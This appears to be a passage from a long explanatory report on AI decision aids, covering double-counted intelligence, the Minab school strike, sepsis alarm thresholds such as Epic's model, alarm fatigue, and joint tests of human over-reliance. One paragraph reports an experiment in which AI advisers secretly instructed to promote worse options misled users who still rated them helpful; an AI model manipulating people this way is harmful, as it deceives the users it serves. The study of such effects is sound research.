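Analysts can notice a rise in false detections because they start rejecting more of the model's boxes than usual, but a missed object leaves no box to reject. The only way to find missed objects is to have people regularly search a sample of the images in which the model found nothing. Even a perfect detector identifies objects only by how they look, so it can detect a roof but not who is under it.

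### Counting one report twice

Combining the evidence can go badly wrong even when every report is honest and every detection is correct. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain warehouse holds missiles. An informant says that it does, and then a partner agency says the same. Taken alone, each report is ten times as likely if the missiles are there as if they are not.

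The calculation is easiest with odds. A chance of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. The informant's report multiplies the odds by 10, making them 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. If the agency has its own independent evidence, its report multiplies them by 10 again, to 100 to 99, or about 50 per cent. But if the agency is only repeating what the same informant told it, its report adds nothing and the chance stays at about 9 per cent.

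Software that treats the two as independent will show 50 per cent either way. If the same story reaches the software by five routes, it will show 99.9 per cent.

The general rule for two reports is

final odds = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂

where *r*₁ is how many times likelier the first report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The second factor, *r*₂, is the same ratio for the second report *given that the first already exists*. A pure copy would appear in either case, so its ratio is 1.

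Often nobody knows whether a report is a copy, and even a modest suspicion that it is removes most of its value. Suppose an independent source would report missiles 80 per cent of the time when they are there and 8 per cent of the time when they are not. If there is an even chance that the second source repeats the first, its report will appear 90 per cent of the time when the missiles are there and 54 per cent of the time when they are not. The ratio falls from 10 to about 1.7, and the second report raises the estimated probability of missiles only from 9 to 14 per cent. With a one-in-ten chance of copying, the two reports together raise it to about a third, compared with about a half if the sources were known to be independent.

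Signs that reports were copied from one another include identical phrasing, the same mistake in a set of coordinates, and confidence that rises although nobody has observed anything new. One good test is to delete a single original source and see how many of its apparent confirmations disappear too. Software can run that test across 179 sources only if every record names the original observer as well as the database that last supplied it. A language model can hide the copying if it summarises three documents without mentioning that two of them quote the third.

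### Ranking and display

Once a target is on the map, Maven proposes ways to strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, the user compares aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. A computer can calculate all of these exactly. The number of people likely to be in a building at ten in the morning is much harder to calculate, and a ranking program needs a rule for when that figure is missing. The worst choice is to treat a missing figure as zero, which makes the places nobody has studied look like the safest to bomb. A reviewer can catch this by checking whether the top-ranked options also have the most blank fields.

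CSIS reports that Maven can bring information about civilian populations into the same interface. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in their AI tools and so do not get them. If he is right, the rankings reflect what militaries ordered, and better data alone would not change them much.

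The last step is the display, where the usual fault is making items of different certainty and age look alike. A doubtful detection gets the same icon as a confirmed one, and a ten-year-old database entry appears on the map beside this morning's drone video. A simple test is to ask a user how old an item is and who reported it. Most users under pressure will not check if they have to leave the screen to do so.

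### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The conflict research group Airwars reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and estimates that between 157 and 168 people died. Iranian state media gave a higher figure.

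The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once been part of that base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show a wall separating the school from the base by 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. By the time of the strike, the school had a website and was active on social media. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

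The United States had apparently never updated its record of the site. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that in March an official told reporters a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Just Security describes the reported cause as an outdated target code at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Intelligence officers are supposed to check the agency's older entries against newer imagery. But Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that Iran's navy had not been one of the agency's priorities. That may be why nobody had checked the entry for a naval base for so long.

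Two later reports suggest that the military had the information it needed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note. The people choosing targets missed it, partly because the systems involved did not exchange data. This was a failure of matching, since nothing connected the correct information to the relevant record. It also supports the case for Maven, because data fusion is meant to connect such systems.

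The other report points to a different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned that the intelligence was old and needed checking, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". Both accounts can be true, but linking databases would fix only the first problem and might worsen the second by producing more warnings for people to ignore.

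Nearly everything known about the American side of the strike comes from unnamed officials. Egypt Independent reported that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the subsequent delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released the findings as of 26 November 2026.

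The main public finding by an official body came in September, when a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack that resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

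The physical evidence for an American missile is strong, and so is the evidence that the school had been separate from the base for about ten years. An outdated record is the most likely explanation for the mistake. Several leaks support this explanation and it fits the satellite images, but no official document confirming it is public yet.

AI's role is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably a kind of human error common in war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this view. Former military officials explained that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that people select in advance, and had probably come from a list the US has compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving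 targets.

Klare calls AI's role unclear but writes, referring to Central Command's preliminary assessment, that the school went onto an "AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". O'Connor mentions media reports that blamed the strike partly on over-reliance on AI. Neither gives enough detail to judge the claim, and nobody has published evidence that an AI model picked out the school.

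The mistake probably began in a database that people maintained, before any model was involved. The software would still be partly responsible, because a bad record that does little harm in an archive becomes dangerous when a system shows it to an officer as one of a thousand targets to approve. If checking each target properly took half an hour, a thousand would take 500 hours, or 25 hours without a break for each member of a 20-person cell. This is only a rough indication of how a faster pace limits checking, since Central Command may have had many more reviewers, and they did much of the work in advance. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian harm in past operations "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that an AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

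Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing satellite images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible but untested. The military already had software for comparing images, but according to the former officials, reviewers would normally have asked for a comparison only after noticing something odd, and an officer with an outdated record had no reason to find the site odd. To catch such errors, the comparison would have to run automatically on every old record, a task that suits computers better than people.

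### Conflicting and missing reports in disasters

Staff in an emergency control room rarely get information as tidy as the Minab record must have looked. After an earthquake, one caller says a bridge has collapsed and another says they just drove across it. Police, hospitals and aid groups each count the injured, and many people appear in all three totals. Half the town may be unable to call. Emergency managers expect the first figures to be wrong, so they mark reports as unconfirmed and send somebody to check.

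Software that combines data streams should show disagreements between them instead of averaging them away. If one caller reports that a bridge has collapsed and another reports crossing safely, an average of the two reports would not describe the bridge's condition. Both callers may be right if the second crossed ten minutes before the first arrived, or if they mean different bridges, so the first step is to check the times and places. If another route adds only five minutes, the ambulance should take it, and there may be no need to settle the question.

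Missing reports are harder to handle, because silence can be a sign of either safety or serious damage. Suppose a village has a 20 per cent chance of serious flood damage, and nobody there has called for an hour. Suppose also that the phone network fails in 60 per cent of badly damaged villages and 10 per cent of the others. Where the phones still work, somebody calls within the hour from 90 per cent of the badly damaged villages and 10 per cent of the rest. If the control room knows that this village's network is up, the chance of serious damage falls to about 1 per cent. If the network is down, the chance rises to 60 per cent. A program that only counts calls will record zero in both cases and put the village at the bottom of the list.

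After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the largest number of tweets about the storm came from Manhattan, as the researcher Kate Crawford pointed out the following year. Very few came from harder-hit places such as Breezy Point and Coney Island. Responders relying on a map of the tweets would have sent help to the wrong part of the city.

War is as confusing as a flood, and an enemy adds to the confusion with decoys and false messages. Users should therefore be more suspicious of a neat battlefield map than of a messy one. Flood rescuers also find out sooner than soldiers do that a record is wrong, because a boat crew sent to an empty house will report it within the hour.

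### What the display should reveal

For each item, the display should give the original source, the date when somebody last observed the object, and what the system does not know about it. A building's database entry may carry yesterday's date because a technician copied it to a new server, although nobody has looked at the building for ten years. In the Minab case, a useful entry might have read: "Naval building. Source: target database. Last compared with imagery: no record. Civilian sites within 200 metres: not checked." An officer could have read that in a few seconds, and it would have been hard to mistake for a confirmed target.

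The screen should also group reports that come from the same observer, so that five copies of a report appear as one. It should show which feeds are down and shade the areas they normally cover, because otherwise users can't tell whether an empty area of the map has nothing in it or isn't being monitored. When sources disagree, users need to see the disagreement beside the recommendation.

All of this takes up space, and a screen that showed every doubt about every item would be unreadable. The designer has to choose what to show, and the best guide is whether the information could change the decision. An officer planning tomorrow's evacuation may not need to know how old a weather reading is, but does need to know when the entry for a care home's residents was last updated.

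If CNN's sources are right, though, the software did show how old the intelligence was before the Minab strike, and people went ahead anyway. When hundreds of entries are old, people stop noticing warnings about old data. Because a strike cannot be reversed, it would be safer for the software to keep a record off the strike list until a named person has compared it with recent imagery. This would slow some strikes and occasionally let a real target escape. Commanders who object may argue for a looser rule, but they should have to decide on it before the war starts rather than by clicking past warnings on the first day.

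## Setting the point at which the system raises an alarm

How seriously people take a warning depends partly on how many earlier ones were false. Most warning systems calculate a score, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms.

### How often an alarm is right

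Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of non-cases that do not. A nurse who hears an alarm needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients the system monitors.

*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two sepsis models with very different alarm settings. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) built one for ordinary wards in Philadelphia, with a sensitivity of 26 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. The other, for intensive care, had a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 64 per cent. The table shows how each would perform on the same 10,000 patients, assuming that 200 of them (2 per cent) have sepsis.

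| | Ward model | Intensive-care model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 52 | 180 |
| Cases missed | 148 | 20 |
| False alarms | 196 | 3,528 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 21% | 5% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of a case, as the informant's report did in the warehouse example. The multiplier is the sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases that set off an alarm, which is 26 ÷ 2, or 13, for the ward model and only 90 ÷ 36, or 2.5, for the other model.

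A larger share of the same model's alarms are right where the condition is more common. If 7 per cent of patients had sepsis, about 16 per cent of the intensive-care model's alarms would be right. Giannini and colleagues found that 29 per cent of their model's alarms were right, mainly because 3 to 4 per cent of their patients had sepsis.

When the event to be detected is very rare, even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes this as a lasting problem for people who monitor computer networks for attacks. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with 99 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity gives about one correct alarm in every hundred.

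### What a miss costs

A larger share of the ward model's alarms are right, but it misses 148 of the 200 cases. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Call the cost of a false alarm *F* and the cost of a miss *M*, and let *p* be the probability that a patient has sepsis. Raising an alarm costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, because it is a waste only if the patient is well. Staying silent costs *p* × *M*. The alarm is worth raising when silence would cost more, which works out as

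*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case of sepsis does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm when the predicted probability of sepsis is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. A patient just above that threshold will usually not have sepsis, but the alarm is still worth raising.

If a miss is again weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the ward model's errors total 3,156 units (a false alarm being one unit) and the intensive-care model's total 3,928. Having no system would give a total of 4,000, so the intensive-care model, though more sensitive, would hardly be worth switching on. It does better than the ward model only if a miss is weighted more than about 26 times as heavily as a false alarm.

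*M* should include only the harm that the alarm could prevent. If a doctor has already started treatment, a missing alarm does almost no harm. If treatment prevents half the harm, *M* is half as large and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. A vendor who assumes the alarm could have saved every patient with sepsis will therefore set the threshold too low.

### Why false alarms cost more than the time they take

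The rule treats each alarm separately, although the same few people have to answer all of them. After many false alarms, they respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that between 85 and 99.4 per cent of alarms in clinical settings are invalid, and that intensive-care nurses can face as many as 350 alarms per bed per day. Doctors override between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts, according to *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), though some of the overridden alerts may have been correct.

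Alarm fatigue can reverse the ranking of two models. If staff acted on 90 per cent of the ward model's 248 alarms but only 25 per cent of the other model's 3,708, they would treat about 47 patients with sepsis using the ward model and 45 using the other, even though the other model finds more than three times as many cases.

The cost rule can allow for some of this. If each false alarm makes staff 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond to each of the next 50 real ones, it adds an expected 0.05 misses, which cost one unit at 20 units per miss. The total cost of a false alarm then rises from one unit to two, and the threshold rises from 4.8 to about 9 per cent. A hospital will rarely know the actual reduction in response, but estimating it is probably better than assuming that it is zero.

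Trials can also miss this effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) shows mathematically that a trial which switches advice on and off at random for each decision can overstate the benefit. Staff in such a trial see fewer bad alerts than they would if the system were always on, so they tire of alerts less.

Some developers base the threshold on the number of alarms that staff can handle. Giannini and colleagues chose one that would give about 10 alarms a day across three hospitals. Staff ordered somewhat more tests and fluids after the alarms, but deaths did not change significantly. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes another hospital system, where an earlier screening process produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The team set the replacement's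 threshold at 5 per cent to avoid alarm fatigue, and accepted a sensitivity of 76 per cent, below its goal of 80.

A limit on false alarms should be a number per hour or per shift, because a small percentage can still mean many false alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested a system that listens for hidden hazards on the road. The developers allowed a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but the system checks the sound so often that this came to 58 false alarms an hour. The hourly figure is rough because the test included only about six minutes of hazard-free driving, but few drivers would tolerate a rate close to it.

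Moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms, whereas a better model can reduce both. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that predict whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care, using 362,926 hospital stays. At similar sensitivity, a machine-learning model called eCART flagged 20 per cent of stays and Epic's Deterioration Index flagged 33 per cent. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can calculate without a computer, flagged 32 per cent and caught slightly more cases than either. The research team included someone from AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so eCART's lead needs independent confirmation, but that connection does not explain why the simpler score did better than Epic's.

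### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals that use Epic Systems' patient-record software switched on its sepsis model before outsiders had tested it adequately. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. It flagged 18 per cent of the stays but missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that 12 per cent of alarms were right, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

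Even that figure overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors were already treating many of the sepsis patients it flagged. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients, that is, how often a random patient who developed sepsis got a higher score than a random patient who did not. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported between 76 and 83 per cent, but the Michigan team found 63 per cent. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three outside studies and found 65 per cent.

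Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the Michigan study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model trained that way can score well by picking up signs that a clinician already suspects sepsis. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites later research that supports this explanation. The model's accuracy fell from 87 per cent to 63 per cent with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

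Those results are for the first version, which more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using in August 2025. The second version, which Epic released in 2022, is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 stays and emergency visits in four American health systems, after each had tuned it to its own patients. It ranked patients correctly between 82 and 92 per cent of the time and beat the old version at every site. It still did fairly well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis.

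False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. If every score above the threshold raised an alarm, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

The ratio of false to true alarms depends on whether they are counted by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version, without local tuning, at three hospitals near Boston. They found 6 false alarms for each true one when counting by patient, and 24 when counting by prediction. Counting by patient treats someone who sets off ten false alarms in a night as a single mistake, but the nurse has to answer all ten. A buyer should ask which count a vendor has used.

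Hospitals often mute repeat alarms for some hours. Wong and colleagues estimated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alarms without making them more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found a worse effect. With muting, the model ranked patients correctly only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They think that early false alarms silenced later alarms that would have been correct.

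A system that keeps track of what it has already reported may avoid needless repeat alarms. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from several language-model agents that share a record of each patient's course. It holds back repeats but raises a new alarm if the problem gets worse or returns. The researchers tested it on old intensive-care records, looking for organ failure and sepsis. A simple threshold rule caught 85 per cent of these events, with 45.3 alarms for each event caught. Muting the rule for 12 hours cut the alarms to 5.9 per event caught, but also cut the share of events caught to 70 per cent. The new system caught 71 per cent, with 2.6 alarms per event caught. This is a large improvement, but the test could not measure alarm fatigue because nobody had to answer the alarms.

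### Checking that 5 per cent means 5 per cent

The cost rule works only if the system's probabilities are calibrated, as Watson's had to be for betting. Some scores are not probabilities. The Epic model, for example, scores patients from 0 to 100, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25 per cent chance of sepsis.

To check calibration, a hospital can run the system silently, group patients with similar predictions, and count the cases in each group. Among 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of about 5 per cent, roughly 50 should develop sepsis. Chance could easily produce anything from 36 to 64 cases, so 55 is no cause for concern, but 75 would show that the system underestimates the risk. With only 100 patients in the group, the check could miss quite a large error. The groups near the alarm threshold matter most, because an error there changes which patients trigger an alarm.

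A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a Dutch model for general practice that researchers also tried on patients at a teaching hospital. The model ranked these patients correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, but 1.4 to 1.5 times as many had sepsis as it had predicted. With an error of that size, it would estimate a true risk of 6 per cent as about 4 per cent, and the patient would fall below a threshold of 4.8 per cent.

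One common cause is a different base rate. Suppose a model trained on data from a hospital where 2 per cent of patients have sepsis is used in one where 6 per cent do. If nothing else differs, the odds it gives are too low by a factor of about three, so a patient it rates at 4.8 per cent has a true risk of between 13 and 14 per cent. Multiplying the odds by that factor corrects the error.

Usually other things differ too, such as how often nurses take blood pressure or how early the laboratory reports results. The hospital then has to fit a new curve that converts the model's scores to the frequencies it observes locally, and test the curve on different patients. If the curve never falls as the score rises, it does not reverse the order of any two patients, so it cannot correct a model that ranks them badly.

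For similar reasons, hospitals should not copy each other's thresholds. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the Epic score threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's setting. Conditions at a single hospital can also change quickly. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused the first version's alarms in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alarms.

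### A number, a colour or a bare alarm

An alarm that gives no further information suits a situation with one obvious response and no time to think. Its weakness is that it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, 66 per cent of the strongest alerts were right but only 25 per cent of the weakest, so a doctor would want to know how strong each alert was.

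Colours can show how serious a warning is, provided that each one is tied to an action. *Application of an AI-Based Pediatric Early Warning Score* (Xie, Shi and Peng, 2026) describes a children's hospital in Guangzhou that uses four. Green means no treatment is needed, yellow means telling a senior nurse, orange means bringing in the head nurse or team leader, and red means calling a doctor, either within 15 minutes or at once. Of 1,233 children, 48 per cent had a score high enough to count as a warning, and 11 per cent of those went on to intensive care. Calling a doctor for every warning would have been impractical, but the lowest warnings were green and so needed no treatment.

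Each change of colour is a threshold, and the rule for weighing false alarms against misses applies to it. Asking a nurse to look is a small burden, so yellow can start at a low risk. If calling a doctor to a child who turns out to be well is five times as bad as a needless check by a nurse, and a miss is still 20 times as bad, the threshold for calling a doctor is 5/(5 + 20), or 20 per cent. The colours do not show these judgements, however, and they make a patient just below a boundary look quite different from one just above it.

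A probability avoids that problem and lets a doctor combine the system's estimate with facts that are not in the record. But it is useful only if it is calibrated, and "5 per cent" can reassure a doctor when it is a reason to examine the patient. The best choice for most wards is probably a number together with the action the hospital expects at that level. Gao and colleagues suggest adding the time within which staff should respond and a graph of the patient's recent trend. Researchers have tested confidence colours on doctors to find out whether such displays help people reject wrong advice.

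### Fewer alarms for a busy watch officer

None of these thresholds depends on how busy the person on duty is. Conklin and colleagues propose one that does, for the sailor who watches for cyberattacks on a submarine's network of nearly a thousand devices. That sailor also tracks other vessels and helps plan the use of weapons. Serious intrusions appear in the same list as old printer software and faults that nobody can fix at sea.

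The proposed system would estimate the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 vessels nearby or three manoeuvres within an hour would each count as high load. Under high load, the system would raise the threshold for low-value alerts and handle those alerts itself. It would also estimate how exposed the network is, and lower the threshold when outside communications are open. If the submarine can communicate, the system could also send doubtful cases to specialists ashore.

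This partly fits the cost rule, since interrupting someone who is avoiding a collision does more harm than interrupting someone on a quiet watch. But a miss may also do more harm, because, as Conklin and colleagues themselves point out, the busiest moments are often those when a real intrusion would do the most damage. If both harms triple, the threshold should stay the same.

The proposal is meant to hide only low-value alerts. But the software decides which alerts are low-value, and an attack may consist of several minor events that look harmless one at a time. An attacker who knew the rules could also wait for a busy hour or try to create one. For that reason, the proposal leaves out some signals that an attacker might influence, such as how quickly the display changes, but it still counts the volume of alerts.

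Conklin and colleagues require two safeguards. The system must keep everything it hides so that someone can audit it later, and it must regularly make the sailor review a sample of it. An audit helps to correct the rules but may come too late to stop an intrusion. The forced reviews could catch one in time, but they use some of the attention that the system was meant to save. Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that the submarine's data can predict when a sailor will review alerts badly, but nobody has yet shown this.

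Ranking alerts is a less risky way to save attention than hiding some of them, because the low-ranked ones stay on the list. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested five ranking methods on eight sets of security alerts. Ranking by severity worked, as did ranking by how many alerts, or how many different kinds, occurred in the same place within a short time. Ranking by rarity did not work significantly better than chance. Looking for clusters could reveal an attack made up of minor events, each of which a filter would hide. On a submarine, the system could hold low-ranked alerts until the sailor's workload falls, show how many are waiting, and interrupt the sailor if several start to point to the same part of the network.

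## Measuring whether people follow wrong advice

A well-chosen alarm threshold does little good if the person on duty dismisses real alarms or acts on false ones. Vendors usually test their software without users, on old cases with known answers. These tests measure how good the advice is, but not what people will do with it.

An AI tool can score much higher on its own than doctors do when they use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Half could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the median scores for diagnostic reasoning as 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.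 GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

A hospital that knew only the last figure would have expected a large improvement. The trial did not measure why the doctors didn't improve that much. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

### Designing a joint test

A joint test measures the person and the system together. In the simplest version, people work on the same cases with or without the aid, as in the flight simulations, and are assigned to a group at random. The people without it should keep the reference books, internet searches and colleagues they normally rely on, or the aid will get credit for replacing things the testers took away.

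Researchers can also randomize cases instead of people, so that everyone does some cases with the aid and some without. This needs fewer participants because it compares each person with themselves. But habits from the aided cases can carry over into the unaided ones.

A good system makes few mistakes, so testers usually have to plant some. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time will give wrong advice in only about 10 of 200 cases, too few to show how people respond. The best planted errors are ones the system has made before, since an absurd invented error is too easy to reject. Planting too many can make people suspicious of advice they would normally trust. Testers can't ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, so this part of the test has to use simulated or old cases.

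Participants should record their own answer before they see the advice and a final answer afterwards. Comparing the two answers shows whether the advice led a doctor astray or the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. However, asking for a first answer can change the behaviour being tested. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more. A test that always asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate over-reliance on a product that shows its advice straight away. To check for this, testers can ask for a first answer in only half the aided cases and see whether the final answers differ between the two halves.

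Comparing first and final answers also can't replace the unaided group. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on one day, the second time with a language model's help. Any improvement could have come partly from looking at the cases again. A group that answered twice without help would have shown how large that effect was.

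Results also depend on what testers count as success. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps, to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. A manager who counted finished tasks would have ranked them above the experts, who more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output.

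Participants' opinions of whether a system helped them do not reliably show whether it misled them, so studies also need to score their answers. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated options for everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. In the financial decisions, they moved up to 38 percentage points more people towards it. Even so, 87 per cent of the people who consulted one of these advisers called it helpful, as did 79 per cent of those who consulted a second one that also used known persuasion techniques, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral adviser.

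### Three rates to report

A joint test should report at least three rates:

- The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that people reject.
- The missed-problem rate is the share of real problems the system failed to flag that the person also missed.

The first covers commission errors and the third covers omission errors. Each needs a comparison with unaided people on the same cases. If 40 per cent of unaided doctors would make the same mistake as the system, then 57 per cent agreement among aided doctors suggests an effect of about 17 percentage points, not 57. Testers can find the unaided rate by running the system on the unaided group's cases and hiding its advice.

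The missed-problem rate is easy to forget because a test that plants only false flags and wrong diagnoses cannot measure it. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors, but a drop that large is a good reason to include unflagged problems in every test.

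### How a team can score below its own system

Suppose a system is right in 180 of 200 cases, and people working alone are right in 160. People accept 95 per cent of the system's right advice and 70 per cent of its wrong advice. Suppose too that they always reach the right answer when they reject wrong advice, and always reach a wrong answer when they reject right advice.

People then accept 171 of the 180 right answers and replace the other 9 with wrong ones. They accept 14 of the 20 wrong answers and correct the other 6. Together, people and the system get 177 answers right (171 + 6), which is more than people alone but 3 fewer than the system alone.

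In general, if the system is right in a share *s* of cases, and people accept a share *a* of its right advice and *w* of its wrong advice, then

team accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *w*)

The team beats the system only if people correct more of its wrong answers than they overturn right ones. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice in this example, so rejecting even a small share of it lowers the team's score considerably. Suppose a manager warns the staff about automation bias, and they then accept only 50 per cent of wrong advice but 85 per cent of right advice. Over-reliance has fallen by 20 points, yet the team's score drops from 177 to 163, hardly better than having no system. To reach 181 and beat the system, the staff would have to accept only 50 per cent of the wrong advice while still accepting 95 per cent of the right advice.

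The example assumes that a person who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer. That is always true for a yes-or-no question. But a patient may have any of dozens of illnesses, and a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one. If that happened half the time, the team would score 174.

The total also doesn't show where the errors fall. If people alone are right 80 per cent of the time on every kind of case, they would correctly judge 16 of the 20 cases the system gets wrong. With the system's advice, they correctly judge only 6. The aid therefore loses 10 right answers on these cases and gains 27 on the others. If an error on the cases the system gets wrong does more than 2.7 times as much harm as an error on the others, the aid does more harm than good despite the higher total score.

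Twenty pieces of wrong advice are not enough to estimate the 70 per cent reliably. If people accept 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent. With 100 pieces of wrong advice and the same acceptance rate, the range narrows to between 60 and 78 per cent. But because the test contains far more wrong advice than real work does, the testers can't just count the team's right answers. They have to measure *a* and *w* in the test and put them into the formula with the system's real accuracy.

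### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

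According to Sánchez, inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 per cent for very experienced readers. Experience clearly helped, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the supposed AI was wrong. The study did not compare these results with unaided readings, so the gaps combine the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. They also do not predict the number of errors in a clinic, where a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long.

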